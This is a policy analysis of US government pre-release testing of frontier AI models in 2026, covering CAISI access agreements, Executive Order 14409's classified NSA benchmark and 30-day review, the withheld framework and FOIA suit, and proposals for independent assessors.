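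In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models (Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Those agreements dated from 2024 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI was to assess the models' capabilities and help improve their security. Officials could influence how and when models came out through their reviews, but they were not blocking releases (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

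In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements hadn't provided for public transparency about tests either. Customers and other researchers would not learn what CAISI had found, though the developer still would.

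#### The September request

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had examined them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

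Politico reported that the companies didn't object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). After the request, Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

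The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The security reason has some force, because if a model can find flaws in American systems, the US government has an interest in repairing them before more people use the model. But Britain was asking to test models for safety, and a joint or simultaneous review could have protected American systems without excluding testers who have published some of the most detailed results on cyber capabilities. The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that UK AISI's access depends on both the developer and the developer's home government, and that either can end that access without breaking a law.

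### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the American changes on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on testing, covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", not biological weapons or loss of control.

Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The head of NIST has a consulting role in Section 3 as a whole but not in this decision, although NIST has written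 most of the government's public guidance on evaluation.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

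Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as several news reports said, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply, although the NSA might not manage a thorough test in that time. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that the figure had come down from 90. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

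Trusted partners use the models but don't check the government's verdict. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes governments that want to see a model first, independent evaluators who test whether it is safe, and security researchers who use it to find and fix flaws. The order provides for governments and security researchers. It gives independent evaluators no role of their own, although the government may share assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

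Under Trump's order, whether a model is covered depends on a classified threshold with no public substitute, so a developer may have to ask the government to find out. Biden's order avoided a similar problem by setting a public limit on computing power, which companies could check for themselves.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the order gives the NSA no power to stop a release because of a test result. The order also doesn't specify what the government should do if a model scores very high on the benchmark, beyond treating it as covered.

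### The seven-page framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

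The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Companies outside the process would not see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participants (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

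Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

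The government responded in September with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The government then agreed to produce key documents but declined at the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and its list of the withheld records. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. The list still gives outsiders a few facts:

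- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites for its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The framework is seven pages long, which could be enough for rules on confidentiality and access but leaves little room for a detailed test protocol. That protocol is more likely to be in the classified benchmarking process.

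The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, unless the government classified the document later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### Does the method need to be secret?

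There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A realistic hacking test may use an unpatched flaw, and publishing it would give attackers a way in. The tasks could also reveal which techniques the NSA knows, and secrecy keeps them out of training data. The results may be sensitive too, because an adversary who learned that a model could break into a certain kind of system might try to steal the model or build its own before defenders were ready.

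In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It said the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which companies would normally expect officials to protect.

These reasons apply much less to the general procedure. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the NSA allows ten attempts per task, tests with safeguards off, or uses the upper end of an uncertainty interval. A developer might try to keep a model just below a published threshold, but that would be difficult while the questions remained secret. The order's drafters seem to have recognised some of this difference, since they classified the benchmarking and left the framework unclassified.

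Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company that hasn't seen the rules can't plan for a 30-day review or judge whether to volunteer for one. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* made a similar point about companies that officials hadn't briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

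The review reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)). If so, it leaves out open models, for which a check before release matters most. A developer can add a filter to a closed model after finding a problem, but can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

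#### One body sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

Even careful evaluators make such mistakes, as the faulty grading on CORE-Bench showed. If the NSA's benchmark had similar faults, a very capable model could score below the threshold and escape designation. The developer would have little reason to complain, and no outsider would know there was anything to investigate. A faulty test could also cause a harmless model to be designated, delaying its release.

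The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These nonprofit centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do classified work and have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

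This would let someone else check the method without publishing the test questions, so it is a better answer to the security argument than demanding openness. But the extra step would take time, and the government may have only 30 days with a model. To save time, the centres could examine the benchmark before any model arrives and then repeat only surprising or borderline results.

The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is wrong. Rotating the work among several centres would reduce this pressure, as would sending their findings to Congress as well as to the NSA. Neither would address the Cato Institute's (2026) objection that the public won't learn the reasoning behind any outcome.

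### Who decides what happens next

The table shows who does each job in the main arrangements outside the EU. Here "method" means the method of the outside check.

| Arrangement | Sets the method | Runs the test | Reviews the developer's evidence | Decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private confirmation | Mostly the developer | The developer; the assessor may repeat it | The assessor | The developer |
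| Private robustness testing | The assessor | The assessor | Only if the developer asks | The developer |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | Not its main purpose | The developer |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | CAISI | Not the stated purpose | The developer, though reviews may influence it |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | The government | Not mentioned | The NSA designates; the developer formally decides on release |

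The European Commission can run its own tests on a model and order corrective measures if the provider has broken the law. None of the arrangements in the table gives an outsider comparable power.

In practice, the US government has had more influence over releases than the last row suggests. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini described as effectively taking them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

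The order's bar on licensing doesn't rule out such interventions. It stops officials from using Section 3 to create a permit system but doesn't change other laws, such as those on exports. A developer that has seen the government restrict a rival's model may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test. The government can therefore affect a release without publishing a threshold, a test result or a rule that connects them, and a company that disagrees has no published standard to cite.

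Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would make the government's power explicit. It would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It would also make the federation's objection more serious, because a mistake in a classified benchmark could then lead to a penalty as well as a designation.
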